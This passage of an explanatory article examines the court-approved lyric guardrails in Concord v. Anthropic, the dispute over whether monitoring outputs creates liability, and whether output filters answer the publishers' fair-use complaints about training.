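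A new filter trained with the old filter's flags as labels would repeat the old one's errors. In the example with 10 million requests, about 40,000 of the 40,095 flagged requests are harmless, but the new filter would be trained to treat them all as harmful. It would also learn nothing from the five harmful requests that the old filter missed. A person, or at least a better model, has to check the labels before training.

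### The guardrails in Concord v. Anthropic

In October 2023, the music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic. They say Anthropic trained Claude on the lyrics of 499 songs and that Claude reproduced those lyrics for users. They asked the court for an injunction while the case continued, and the two sides settled the part of that request about outputs. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which Judge Eumi Lee approved on 2 January 2025, sets out the terms.

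Anthropic must keep its existing "guardrails", which it says are meant to prevent infringing outputs, and apply similar ones to the text going into and out of new models. It may change them as long as they don't become materially less effective. If the publishers find that lyrics still get through, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and say in writing when and how it will fix the problem, or that it won't. The notices can cover partial copies and derivative works as well as exact copies.

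The agreement doesn't specify an error rate or how the guardrails work. It relies on the publishers to test Claude and complain, which three large music companies can do far more easily than an independent songwriter. Under its terms, nothing in the agreement is an admission of liability, but Universal called it an effective acknowledgement of the publishers' claims about outputs, in a statement quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved guardrails*.

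The publishers then used the guardrails as evidence against Anthropic. In March 2025 Lee dismissed their claim that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by its users, because they had not shown that anyone other than their own investigators had obtained lyrics. They tried again with Anthropic's records of prompts and outputs. They said the word "lyric" appeared in more than 170,000 of these records over nine days before the suit, according to Complete Music Update's *Guardrails aren't proof of infringement says Anthropic* (2025). That count must include requests from many people who wanted help with their own songs.

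Anthropic replied that automated guardrails don't give a company knowledge of particular infringements. Lee let the claim proceed in October. She found it plausible that Anthropic had learned of specific infringements by analysing prompts and outputs, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025).

This gave AI companies a reason not to monitor closely for infringement, since they could become liable for what they found. The Supreme Court's *Cox v. Sony* decision in March 2026 reduced that risk by requiring intent. The publishers dropped their claims about users' infringement the following month, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). They still argue that Anthropic itself infringes when Claude outputs lyrics.

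### Does an output filter answer a complaint about training?

The agreement left the dispute about training open. In March 2025 Lee refused to bar Anthropic from training on the lyrics while the case continued. She explained that the publishers were asking her to define a licensing market before anyone had settled whether training was fair use (Sookman, 2025, *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments*).

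The publishers think a filter doesn't solve the problem, because Anthropic copied the lyrics before any user typed a prompt, and blocking an answer later doesn't undo the copying. A filter also leaves the weights unchanged, and they may still store the text, as Llama 3.1 stored *Harry Potter*. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers also argue that Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics so that it could supply them on request. If so, the outputs show what the training was for, and adding a filter later doesn't change that purpose. The publishers say Anthropic added the guardrails only after they sued.

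They also complain about outputs that the filter lets through. An advertiser might have Claude write a jingle instead of paying a songwriter. If the lyrics don't copy an existing song, a filter that looks for existing songs won't stop them. This complaint is the market dilution theory from *Kadrey v. Meta*, and better matching wouldn't address it.

Anthropic argues that fair use depends on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. If training teaches Claude how language works and users don't receive the lyrics, the company contends, nobody gets a substitute for the songs. Older law gives this argument some support. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of whole books for its search engine, partly because users saw only short snippets. Similarly, the authors who sued in Bartz v. Anthropic had not alleged that any copy of their books reached a user.

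According to PayAuthors, Anthropic says that it used guardrails long before it strengthened them and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs in evidence. It also quotes Universal, which told investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue".

Both arguments can be partly right because they answer different complaints. A filter that works well is good evidence against the claim that Claude replaces lyric websites, which bears on the fourth fair use factor. It doesn't show whether machine-written songs reduce demand for human ones, and if copying works for training required permission, a filter doesn't provide it. Its value as a defence also depends on how well it worked at the time, so a low error rate in 2026 is weak evidence about what Claude gave users in 2023.

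Lee has found it hard to separate these questions. At a hearing on 21 October 2026, she asked the publishers how Claude's ability to write lyrics threatens demand for their own, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Their lawyer said Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics in six months. The requests show interest in machine-written lyrics, but not that anyone would otherwise have paid a songwriter.

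Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she also suggested "mash-up" lyrics, which combine existing songs, might be fair use. If she is right, a filter that blocks all recognisable borrowing would block some lawful outputs. Nine days later, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She does not appear to have ruled yet.
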